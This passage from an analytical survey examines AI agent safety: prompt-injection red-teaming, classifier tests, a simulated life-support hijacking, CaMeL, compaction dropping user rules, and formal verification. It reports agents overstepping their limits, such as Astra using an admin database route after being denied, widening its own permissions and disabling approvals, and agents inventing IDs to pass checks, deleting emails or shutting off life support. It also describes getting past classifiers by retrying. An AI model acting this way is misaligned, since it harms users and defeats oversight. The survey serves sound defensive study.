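Nasr and colleagues point to one kind of training that had worked in image recognition, in which the attacks keep improving during the training itself. OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, and a group of defender models together. In each round:

1. The software picks a task, a goal for the attacker (such as deleting a directory) and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result.
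2. GPT-Red writes an attack and can test it on the defender before submitting a final version.
3. The defender works on its task and encounters the attack.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Training updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

GPT-Red found working attacks against all of OpenAI's GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it found more successful attacks than the human participants. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

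Astra's results show how two very different numbers can describe the same model. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, on its internal tests of prompt injection through outside content. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, an attacker given 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

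These figures measure different things. The internal score is an average over all the attacker's queries, so failed attempts raise it. An attacker who failed 475 times and succeeded on the 476th try would give the defender a score of 99.79%. The Gray Swan figure measures how often at least one of 15 attempts worked. If each attempt succeeded independently at the internal rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.1% of the time.

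The attacks also differ, which could explain the rest of the gap. Gray Swan selected its 1,810 attacks from competitions held in 2026. OpenAI's internal tests use automated attacks from the GPT-Red project, so these may resemble the attacks used to train Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained against GPT-Red, and its 27.0% result suggests resistance to one attacker carries over only partly to others.

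The 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts also doesn't measure what a more persistent attacker could achieve. If every scenario has the same success rate per attempt, that rate is about 0.6%, and 100 attempts would succeed at least once 45% of the time. If attacks always succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, 100 attempts would achieve no more than 15. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied repeated attacks on medium-sized open-weight models and found that success did not follow a single power law as attempts increased. A developer therefore can't safely extrapolate from 15 attempts to 10,000.

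### Tests of auto mode

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have led to an irreversible action such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario 10 times per configuration, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
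|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

If the 720 trials for each Claude model were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten different attacks. If the ten runs always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The truth depends on the correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario. The effective number of trials is

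720 / (1 + 9ρ),

which gives 131 trials and a limit of about 2.3% if ρ is 0.5.

Even the 4% limit applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the tested models faced attacks tuned to its own weaknesses. The test also provides little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto-review made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

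Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested the classifier on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

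This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, Apollo's comparison used the same attacks before and after the change, so it does not show how well the new classifier would stop attacks designed to defeat it. An attacker can also retry. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, and if each attempt independently had a 7% chance of getting through, an attacker who had already persuaded the agent to try would succeed within three attempts about 20% of the time. Anthropic warns that the attacks were built to find weaknesses, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

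### Hijacked agents in simulated life support

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, October 2026) examined whether high stakes make an agent harder to redirect. It put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four and instructed them to keep the crew alive. The attacker could not change any sensor or tool, and could only add text to a message that the agent had to read every shift. The attack began on the seventh shift. The agent could see the air getting worse and could restore the equipment at any time.

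Habdank ran 893 episodes and kept 720 after technical checks. In 35 of those 720, the entire crew died while the agent kept life support off. Results varied greatly between models. When the instructions described the attacker's channel as a trusted source of assignments, Grok 4.6 shut down life support in all 15 episodes and Grok 4.7 in all 6. The GPT models faced a different version of the attack, so their results can't be compared directly with Grok's. On a trusted channel, GPT-5.6 shut down life support in 16 of 17 episodes and GPT-6 in 1 of 33. Claude Sonnet 5 did not shut down life support in any of its 13 episodes across three types of channel.

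The description of the channel often mattered more than the attack itself. Grok 4.7 refused in all 6 episodes when the same text arrived as a message from a peer. Habdank also ran a similar attack that asked the agent only to skip a harmless check. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one, although the comparison is uninformative for models that refused both.

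An input filter that looks for dangerous commands would have found none in 70 of the 90 episodes in which the lethal attack led to a shutdown, because the agent acted before the injected text had named any equipment. A check on the action itself could still have stopped the shutdown.

Most conditions had between 6 and 20 episodes, and even zero shutdowns in six episodes is compatible with a true rate of 39%. Habdank reused the attacks that had worked best in earlier trials, mainly against Grok, and did not retune them for the newer models. GPT-6's 1 in 33 therefore comes from attacks designed for its predecessors. Some agents may also have suspected that they were in a simulation. Grok 4.7 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning before the attack in 75% of episodes, but that did not stop it from shutting down life support.

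### CaMeL

People who hold the fourth position would rather make the attacker's search pointless. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's last message. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, it works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch Bob's message, extract the address, send the report.
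2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps. It passes Bob's message to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

If Bob's message contains a hidden order to delete all files, the order may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no deletion step and the quarantined model cannot add one. An attacker could still change the address the report is sent to. An earlier two-model design by Willison had this weakness, which is why CaMeL adds labels and policies. A policy can block the report from being sent to anyone who is not allowed to read it.

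The guarantee is that planted text cannot add a tool call to the program, and that every call satisfies the policies. It holds for every text the attacker might try, so retrying or searching more cleverly does not help the attacker. It assumes that the interpreter works correctly, that the labels are right and that the request came from the user.

The main drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without reading the data. Planning this way is easy for the report but hard for debugging, where each error message determines the next step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Good results on AgentDojo's email and banking tasks may not carry over to a day-long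 coding session.

CaMeL also leaves several kinds of harm open:

- Planted text can still change values that the policies accept. If the program says "pay the invoice if it is overdue", a false date can trigger the payment.
- The privileged model can write a destructive program by itself. Nobody attacked the users who lost their home directories in July, so only a suitable policy could have saved their files.
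- A developer can trust the wrong source. If the privileged model took its instructions from the trusted channel in Habdank's experiment, CaMeL would treat the attacker's message as a legitimate request.
- The interpreter checks its policies when each call is due, so it may refuse the third step of a plan after two irreversible steps have run. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, partly so that software can verify a plan before it starts.

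### Security games

A claim that an agent is "robust" means little unless it states what the attacker can do. Cryptographers specify this with a security game, in which an adversary with given powers tries to make a system fail. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* applies this method to AI systems, including agents and the software that controls their permissions.

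The definition starts with a test φ that decides whether a result is acceptable, given the user's prompt and the other material the model received. A system is p-complete if its results pass φ with probability at least p when no attacker interferes. In the game, the designer first lists the adversary's powers, such as seeing the model's weights, tampering with its training data, querying it or inserting text into what it reads. The adversary wins if the result fails φ, and its advantage is

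Pr(adversary wins) − (1 − p).

An attacker's advantage is the agent's failure rate under attack minus its failure rate in ordinary use, so it excludes failures that would happen anyway. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time in ordinary use and 8.5% under attack, the advantage is 8.4 percentage points. The system is secure to level ε if no attacker with the assumed powers and a realistic amount of computing can gain an advantage above ε.

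Under this definition, a successful attack sets only a lower limit on ε, because a better attacker might do more damage. An upper limit requires a proof. For a broad test such as "helpful and harmless", the paper says that no one can implement φ, so a proof about an actual agent seems out of reach. A narrow test is much easier. For example, software can decide from the records whether an agent dropped a production table without approval, and a correct checker that intercepts every call reduces the adversary's advantage on that test to zero.

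The paper also proves that a designer can combine two secure parts, one that proposes results and one that accepts or rejects them. But the part that accepts or rejects results has to be secure, and a simple filter may not be. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. This rules out a general proof that one efficient prompt filter protects every model. It does not show that filters for ordinary models must fail, because the proof constructs a model that shares a secret key with the attacker.

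### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Defenders and critics of measured rates disagree mainly about what happens when attackers spend more effort. A useful test would give skilled people and automated attackers full knowledge of the defense, let them retune their attacks after every fix, and report how their success rate changes with the number of attempts. It would need many different scenarios. If no attack succeeded in 3,000 independent scenarios, the developer could claim a rate below 0.1% for attackers with the same budget.

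If attackers' success stayed equally low when their budget grew from 100 attempts to 10,000, a measured rate would be reasonable evidence of safety against attackers of that strength. If their success kept rising, the rate would mostly reflect how soon the testers stopped. The published results for Astra can't show which is true, because they end at 15 attempts and use attacks that Gray Swan had already collected.

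It is still unclear how much ordinary work an agent can do under CaMeL. Developers could test this by giving the same month of real tasks to an agent with CaMeL and to one without it, then counting the completed tasks and the requests for approval. Attackers would also have to try to break the interpreter and the policies. If the protected agent completed nearly as much and the attacks failed, there would be little reason to let untrusted text choose irreversible actions. If it failed at a large share of the work, many users would probably turn CaMeL off for those tasks, and their safety would again depend on the measured failure rate.

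## Does a measured failure rate hold under ambiguous instructions and in long sessions?

An agent can fail more often in use than its measured failure rate, even when nobody is attacking it. Many tests use clear requests and short runs, while users often write vague requests and keep a session going for hours. The agent may then misunderstand what the user wants or lose track of a rule the user gave it earlier.

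### Readings of one request

The user in Anthropic's incident log who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" could have meant several things. Most branches exist both on a developer's own machine and on a shared server. Some have already been merged, so their changes are also in the main version of the code.

| Reading | What a mistake would cost |
|---|---|
| List the old branches and suggest which to delete | Nothing |
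| Delete merged branches on the user's machine | Almost nothing, because the changes are in the main version |
| Delete all old branches on the user's machine | Unmerged work, which Git usually keeps for a few weeks |
| Delete merged branches on the server | Some confusion for colleagues who still use them |
| Delete all old branches on the server | Colleagues' unmerged work, permanently if nobody has another copy |

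"Old" is ambiguous too. It could mean that nobody has changed the branch for a month, or that it belongs to a finished release.

The user consented to a tidier project, but any of the five readings would make it somewhat tidier. A reasonable rule is that a request authorizes an irreversible action only if the user named the action or can't get what they asked for without it. "Delete every branch on the server older than a year" meets this condition, but "clean up" does not. Anthropic's action classifier, described earlier, sometimes wrongly treated vague requests like "clean up the PR" as consent. Even an explicit request may not be enough if the branch belongs to a colleague.

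When consent is unclear, the agent can ask. Let q be the probability that it has misread the request, L the cost of acting on the wrong reading and c the cost of a question. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

q × L > c.

Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time, and q is the probability that the agent has misread the instruction. If rebuilding a lost branch takes 20 hours, the agent should ask whenever q is above 1 in 1,200. If restoring the branch takes two minutes, it should ask only when q is above 50%. The agent therefore needs to know whether the action is reversible to decide whether to ask. It also needs a good estimate of q, because an agent that is confident in the wrong reading won't ask.

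### Two default rules

An agent also needs a default for actions the user never mentioned. It can treat them as "allowed unless forbidden" and go ahead unless an instruction rules them out, or as "forbidden unless authorized" and go ahead only if the request covers them.

As noted earlier, OpenAI's coding models tend to treat actions as "allowed unless forbidden". Two cases from the deployment simulation of GPT-6 Astra illustrate this. An employee asked Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. When it was denied access through the normal route, Astra used an administrator connection to create them directly in the database. Another employee asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra enabled every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. No one had requested or prohibited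 such broad permissions.

Letting an agent do anything the user hasn't forbidden works only if the user can foresee every harmful step. Limiting the agent to actions the user has authorized avoids this problem, but the agent then asks more questions and leaves more work unfinished. The calculation above suggests using the permissive default for reversible actions and the strict one for irreversible actions.

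### OpenAI's workplace tests

OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each task with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome.

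| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

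The policy greatly reduced unauthorized transactions by Sol. It made little difference overall for Astra, which OpenAI had also trained to be careful with consequential actions. Astra still made some payments and sent some messages without authorization, and these are often harder to reverse than deletions.

OpenAI does not publish the number of runs, so the 0.0% rate for destructive actions does not set an upper limit on the true rate. One of Sol's other rates in the full table is 0.2%, which suggests more than 400 runs, since a single failure in fewer runs would round to a higher figure. If destructive actions were also tested in 400 independent runs, the rule of three would put the true rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. With 400 runs in each condition, Astra's drop in unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% could be due to chance.

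The size of the improvement also depends on the version of the test. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows a reduction relative to Sol of 82% without the policy and 63% with it.

A written policy also can't make the agent wait for an answer. In the AI Security Institute's simulated security challenges, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. If the harness holds the action until a person approves it, the agent can't proceed on an automated reply.

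### Acting without asking

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studied how models respond to incomplete requests. The study split 600 complete instructions, such as math problems and programming tasks, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user first asked how long it would take before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later said how many snowballs he needed and how fast he made them.

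Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The models could ask for missing details, but they often guessed them, gave a full answer too early, and relied on that answer even after later messages contradicted it. Rewording was not the main cause of the drop, because the models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces together in a list.

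Average performance fell mainly because the models became less consistent. Over ten runs of each conversation, scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. These models are old now, and the tasks did not involve irreversible actions. An agent that guesses which database the user means could do far more damage than one that guesses a number in a math problem.

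*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice in simulated software projects. In 186 of its 716 tasks, nobody attacks the agent and the request is reasonable, but the agent can carry it out safely or dangerously. For example, it could fix a problem by making a small change to a database or by resetting the whole thing. In another 241 tasks, a comment, settings file or other document in the project shows that doing exactly what the user asked would be dangerous.

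Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 13 models, but it caused or recommended harm in 60.2% of the tasks with a dangerous shortcut and 63.1% of those with a warning. These rates exclude runs in which the model failed to do the task or refused it unnecessarily. The averages for all models were 68.3% and 82.5%. In the remaining tasks, which contained planted instructions, the average was 70.1%, so the agents were hardly safer without an attacker. In 9% of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 recognized the danger only after it had done the harm, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

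Hu and colleagues chose the tasks for their hidden dangers, so the rates do not describe ordinary work. The scoring may also overcount harm, because a judge model could add violations to those found by fixed rules but could not remove any. All the tested models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests still show that an agent with a low failure rate on clear requests can have a high one when it has to find out for itself what is safe.

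Agents also mistake one resource for another in practice. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page lists a case, dated July 28, 2026, in which a Claude Opus 5 agent reset a live database while repairing a personal project. According to a linked summary, which dates the incident to early August, the command was meant for a disposable test database. The account rests on the developer's own report.

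### How an early rule loses force

In a long session, the user may have stated a rule clearly, but hours before the agent acts. The language model has the rule only as part of the session's text, which it rereads each time it chooses an action, so the rest of that text can weaken the rule's influence.

To produce each token, the model combines information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to one. Suppose, as a simplification, that a rule is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The rule gets 43% of the total weight when the session contains 2,600 other tokens, but only about 5% when it contains 35,000. Models perform many such calculations at once and can learn to give important rules more weight, so a long session does not necessarily weaken a rule's influence.

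In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether 12 models kept following formatting rules during a simulated debugging session. Near the start, each model read a file with eight rules. Some required something, such as an incident number, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report.

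Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have missed the violations. Three of the four models for which Gamage had results for each rule showed this pattern. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules.

In these trials, Gamage also added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, or about 10,000 tokens. Failures rose with the amount of text, while the number of turns had almost no independent effect. In two other models, neutral filler of similar length did much less harm than the tool descriptions, so the content of the added text seems to matter as well as its length.

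Tests of a rule against bullet points are a weak guide to how well a model would follow a rule against deleting data. Bullet points might be reasonable in a detailed report, and safety training does not discourage them. The results are evidence that compliance with a prohibition can decline over time, but weaker evidence of how quickly it would decline for a rule against deletion.

A rule's position can also matter. Earlier research that Gamage builds on found that models use facts less reliably when those facts are in the middle of a long input.

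Studies confirm that performance can fall over a conversation, but the size of the drop varies considerably. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when they received the instruction in pieces, and the models that did best with complete instructions were not always the most robust. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds the same problem in systems that search documents, although at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models changed programs over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behavior that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

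### What compaction removes

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary, usually written by the same model. If the summary omits a rule, the agent continues without that rule.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the session, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions.

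The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). The experiment used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect in seven models and nine tasks. In one task, a company rule prohibited emails to outside addresses, and the user later asked for such an email. The models never broke the rules while they could read them in full, but broke them in 30% of runs after compaction. To separate the effect of compaction from that of length, Chen gave the model GLM-5.1 several versions of the same session. The model broke no rules in the full session of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when a summary left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

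The agent's failure rate can depend on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke a rule in 7% of runs after its own summaries and in 53% after summaries by a DeepSeek model. Changing only the summarizer could therefore make an earlier measurement of the agent useless.

Estimates of how often summaries drop rules vary widely. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues placed a rule at the start of 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated text and used mainly small or open-weight models to summarize it. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, in which 81% of the users' requirements survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave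 alone.

Salle and colleagues also ran newer models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. When compacting the session into a summary, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, even though the instructions explicitly asked for constraints. Losses accumulated because each summary drew on the previous one. About one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

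For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting the session's text more often made little difference to the task scores. The agents could reread their files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in that text. Scoring only the finished program would therefore not reveal that an agent had lost its rules. The lost rules do not explain why some agents cheated in these tests, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

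### The OpenClaw inbox

Wang and colleagues modeled their inbox experiment on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. In a post that Willison reproduces, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. It began deleting her emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

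Fortune (2026) and other outlets covered the incident, and the AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 1542* (2026), but these accounts rest on Yue's own posts. The cause is also uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried to delete all instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. The experiment shows that compaction alone can cause this kind of failure, which makes her explanation plausible.

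Compaction does not explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, because those messages were the newest text in the session. Perhaps the harness did not pass them to the model until the current run finished. A stop command needs to work in the harness, even if the model never receives it.

The emails may have been recoverable. A command in Yue's screenshot refers to moving them to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

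### Why short tests can miss the problem

If the failure rate changes during a session, the compounding formula needs a separate rate for each action. Suppose an agent destroys data in one action in 100,000 while it can read the user's rule. A developer tests it in sessions of 100 actions, which are too short to trigger compaction, and correctly finds that 0.1% of sessions fail. The developer would then predict that 1% of 1,000-action sessions fail.

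Now suppose that the harness compacts the session after 200 actions and drops the rule, and that the failure rate then rises to one action in 1,000. The chance of a failure in the full session is

1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰ × 0.999⁸⁰⁰,

or about 55%. If only one session in five loses the rule, the average is about 12%, still twelve times the prediction. Running more short sessions would not help, because none of them would ever reach the point at which the rate rises.

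These rates are invented, but the problem affects statistical guarantees too. A bound calibrated on short sessions does not cover long ones, because the two are not exchangeable. Developers can test late actions with less compute by starting from recorded sessions that have already gone through compaction. OpenAI's deployment simulation resumes past sessions from their final turn, so the company could report its results by session length and number of compactions.

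### Keeping a rule in force

The simplest remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. It reduced violations from 30% to zero in 189 runs and adds about 47 tokens per compaction. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. The zero rate comes from only nine tasks, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of rule.

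Wang and colleagues used a small model to identify rules in the user's messages, the only text it reads, and add them to a list. The list retained 90% to 95% of the rules. To test whether the agent followed them, the researchers had it choose between two actions, only one of which complied. It chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, which is close to guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

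Restating a rule was less effective in the inbox experiment, where repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. The summary had sometimes turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete emails, which conflicted with the repeated instruction. A summary can therefore cause harm by misstating the task as well as by leaving out a rule.

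Frequent reminders also have limits. When Laban and Hayashi had the simulated user repeat all earlier details in every message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when it received the whole instruction at the start. Gamage, however, reports that repeating the formatting rules before they had faded restored compliance.

Irreversible actions are safer when the agent doesn't have to remember the rule. The harness can enforce a written prohibition, as described under the fourth position, or ask the user to confirm immediately before the action. In the branch example, it should list each branch, whether it is on the server, and who last changed it. This also shows the user how the agent interpreted an ambiguous request. But the harness should ask only before actions that are hard to undo, because people catch fewer dangerous commands as they see more prompts.

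### Tests that would measure each effect

To measure the effect of ambiguity, researchers could write tasks in which they know exactly what the user wants and give each to the agent in three versions. One would authorize the irreversible action, one would forbid it, and one would leave unclear whether it is allowed. If harmful actions were rare in the version that forbids them but common in the unclear one, the agent would be treating actions as allowed unless forbidden. The researchers would also have to count unnecessary questions, since an agent that always asks would look perfectly safe.

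To test long sessions, evaluators could place the same risky decision after 20, 200 and 2,000 actions. At each point, they would compare failure rates when the agent sees the full session (if it still fits in the context window), an ordinary summary, and the same summary with the rule governing the decision added back. This would separate the effect of length from the effect of summarizing. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% would require about 1,100 independent sessions per condition.

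If failures stayed equally rare at every session length while the rule remained visible, developers could keep relying mainly on short tests and concentrate on fixing compaction. If failures rose with length even though the rule was visible, developers would have to test sessions as long as the ones users run, or limit how long an agent can work before it starts a new session.

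## Can the rules that a proof needs be written down?

A harness can enforce a prohibition only after someone has written it down exactly. Critics of the fourth position doubt that people can do this for the harms that matter most. Its defenders answer that nobody has to describe every harm, because a few exact rules can prevent some of the worst losses.

To see what a proof leaves open, let R be everything the real system can do, M everything its mathematical model can do, S the behaviors that satisfy the specification, and A the behaviors the owner would accept. The owner is safe if

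R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ A.

A proof establishes only the middle step, that the specification allows everything the model can do (M ⊆ S). People still have to make sure that the model includes everything the real system can do, and that the owner would accept everything the specification allows.

### Meaning

Suppose an agent proposes `rm -rf archive-2025`. The command doesn't show whether another copy exists or what the user wants, which may appear only in a chat message, or nowhere. A rule that allows deletions in this folder could let the agent destroy the only copy of the company's tax records, but forbidding them could block a cleanup the user asked for.

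*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tests a system that checks agents against promises registered in advance, and examines 22 runs with false alarms. In 15, the user had authorized a recipient only in free text, which the system does not use for its list of allowed recipients. The other seven came from ambiguous rules. In one, the agent listed the same files four times and exceeded a cap as written, but a panel of language models did not count this as a violation.

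### Analysis

Now suppose the agent proposes `rm -rf "$(python3 pick.py)"`, which deletes whatever folder the script `pick.py` names. To judge this command before it runs, a checker has to work out what the script will do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a general method. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

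Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the backups. For any program P, we could write a new program that first simulates P in memory, where P can't touch real files, and then deletes the backups. The new program deletes the backups exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so no such checker can exist. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but checking all their possible states would take far too long.

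A checker that judges programs before they run therefore has three options:

- It can reject everything it can't prove safe, including some safe programs. LeanGuard does this with general shell commands.
- It can restrict the agent to a simpler language in which the question always has an answer, such as single tool calls that name one folder.
- It can allow programs it is unsure about and miss some unsafe ones. A list of forbidden commands has this weakness, since a script can delete files without containing `rm`.

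The theorem limits prediction, but a sandbox can still block a deletion. Once the script has named a folder, the sandbox only has to compare one path with a list. However, the block may come after earlier steps have taken effect. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems, gives another answer in a comment on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own software to be verifiable.

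### The match with reality

Suppose a checker provably lets an agent delete files only under `/scratch`, and someone then attaches the team's shared drive at `/scratch/shared`. The checker lets the agent delete that folder, and the team's files are gone. The proof is correct, but it assumes that everything under `/scratch` is disposable. More generally, *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic checker can still be wrong because of a bad rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact about a tool.

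Wrong labels also bring failure rates back into a system meant to avoid them. If one in 500 storage volumes labeled "test" actually holds production data, an agent that deletes 1,000 volumes labeled "test" each year would destroy two production volumes a year on average, even if its proof is perfect.

### A review of 38 studies

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews progress on these problems. The reviewers searched six databases in late May 2026 for work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents do. They screened 71 records, read 47 in full and kept 38. They rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a medical research scale that runs from High to Very Low.

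They conclude that no existing system gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task. A checker might prove that someone approved each deletion, for example, without showing that the cleanup as a whole leaves the right files in place. The review has four main findings:

- Specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, now an old model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The grammar was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was correct in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.
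- Monitoring agents while they run is the most mature method of enforcement, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.
- Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that tasks end well. In one study on τ-bench, a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They invented user IDs to get past identity checks, and kept trying new ones after each block.
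- No approach is at once sound (it approves nothing unsafe), complete (it rejects nothing safe), scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work.

The numbers are much less certain than the general picture. Seven of the nine claims received the lowest rating, so further studies will probably find substantially different figures. The 24.8% figure is for planning problems, not safety rules. For temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, 44% to 86% of translations were correct, depending on how the translator handled ambiguity.

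The 5% figure comes from two fairly small open-weight models, which might have completed few tasks even without a guard. In the earlier results, by contrast, Agent-C increased the share of tasks completed within the policy, perhaps partly because the model has to replace each blocked call.

One reviewer chose the 38 studies. When three reviewers later screened a repeated search, they agreed on most records but found 11 relevant works that the review had missed. They also judged three of the included studies off topic.

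### Is one layer of enforcement enough?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe, however well engineers build it. Their reason is that the necessary information becomes available at different times:

1. Before the agent acts, software can compare its plan with the user's request and the applicable policies.
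2. Once sensors or queries report the current state of the world, software can check whether the agent is certified to act under those conditions.
3. While the agent acts, software can check that the execution stays within safe limits.

Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who asks a robot to visit three rooms. The plan is authorized, but one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and a resident steps into the corridor on the way to another. Checking the plan alone could not have caught either problem. They argue that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must leave one of these questions unanswered or contain the three stages under another name.

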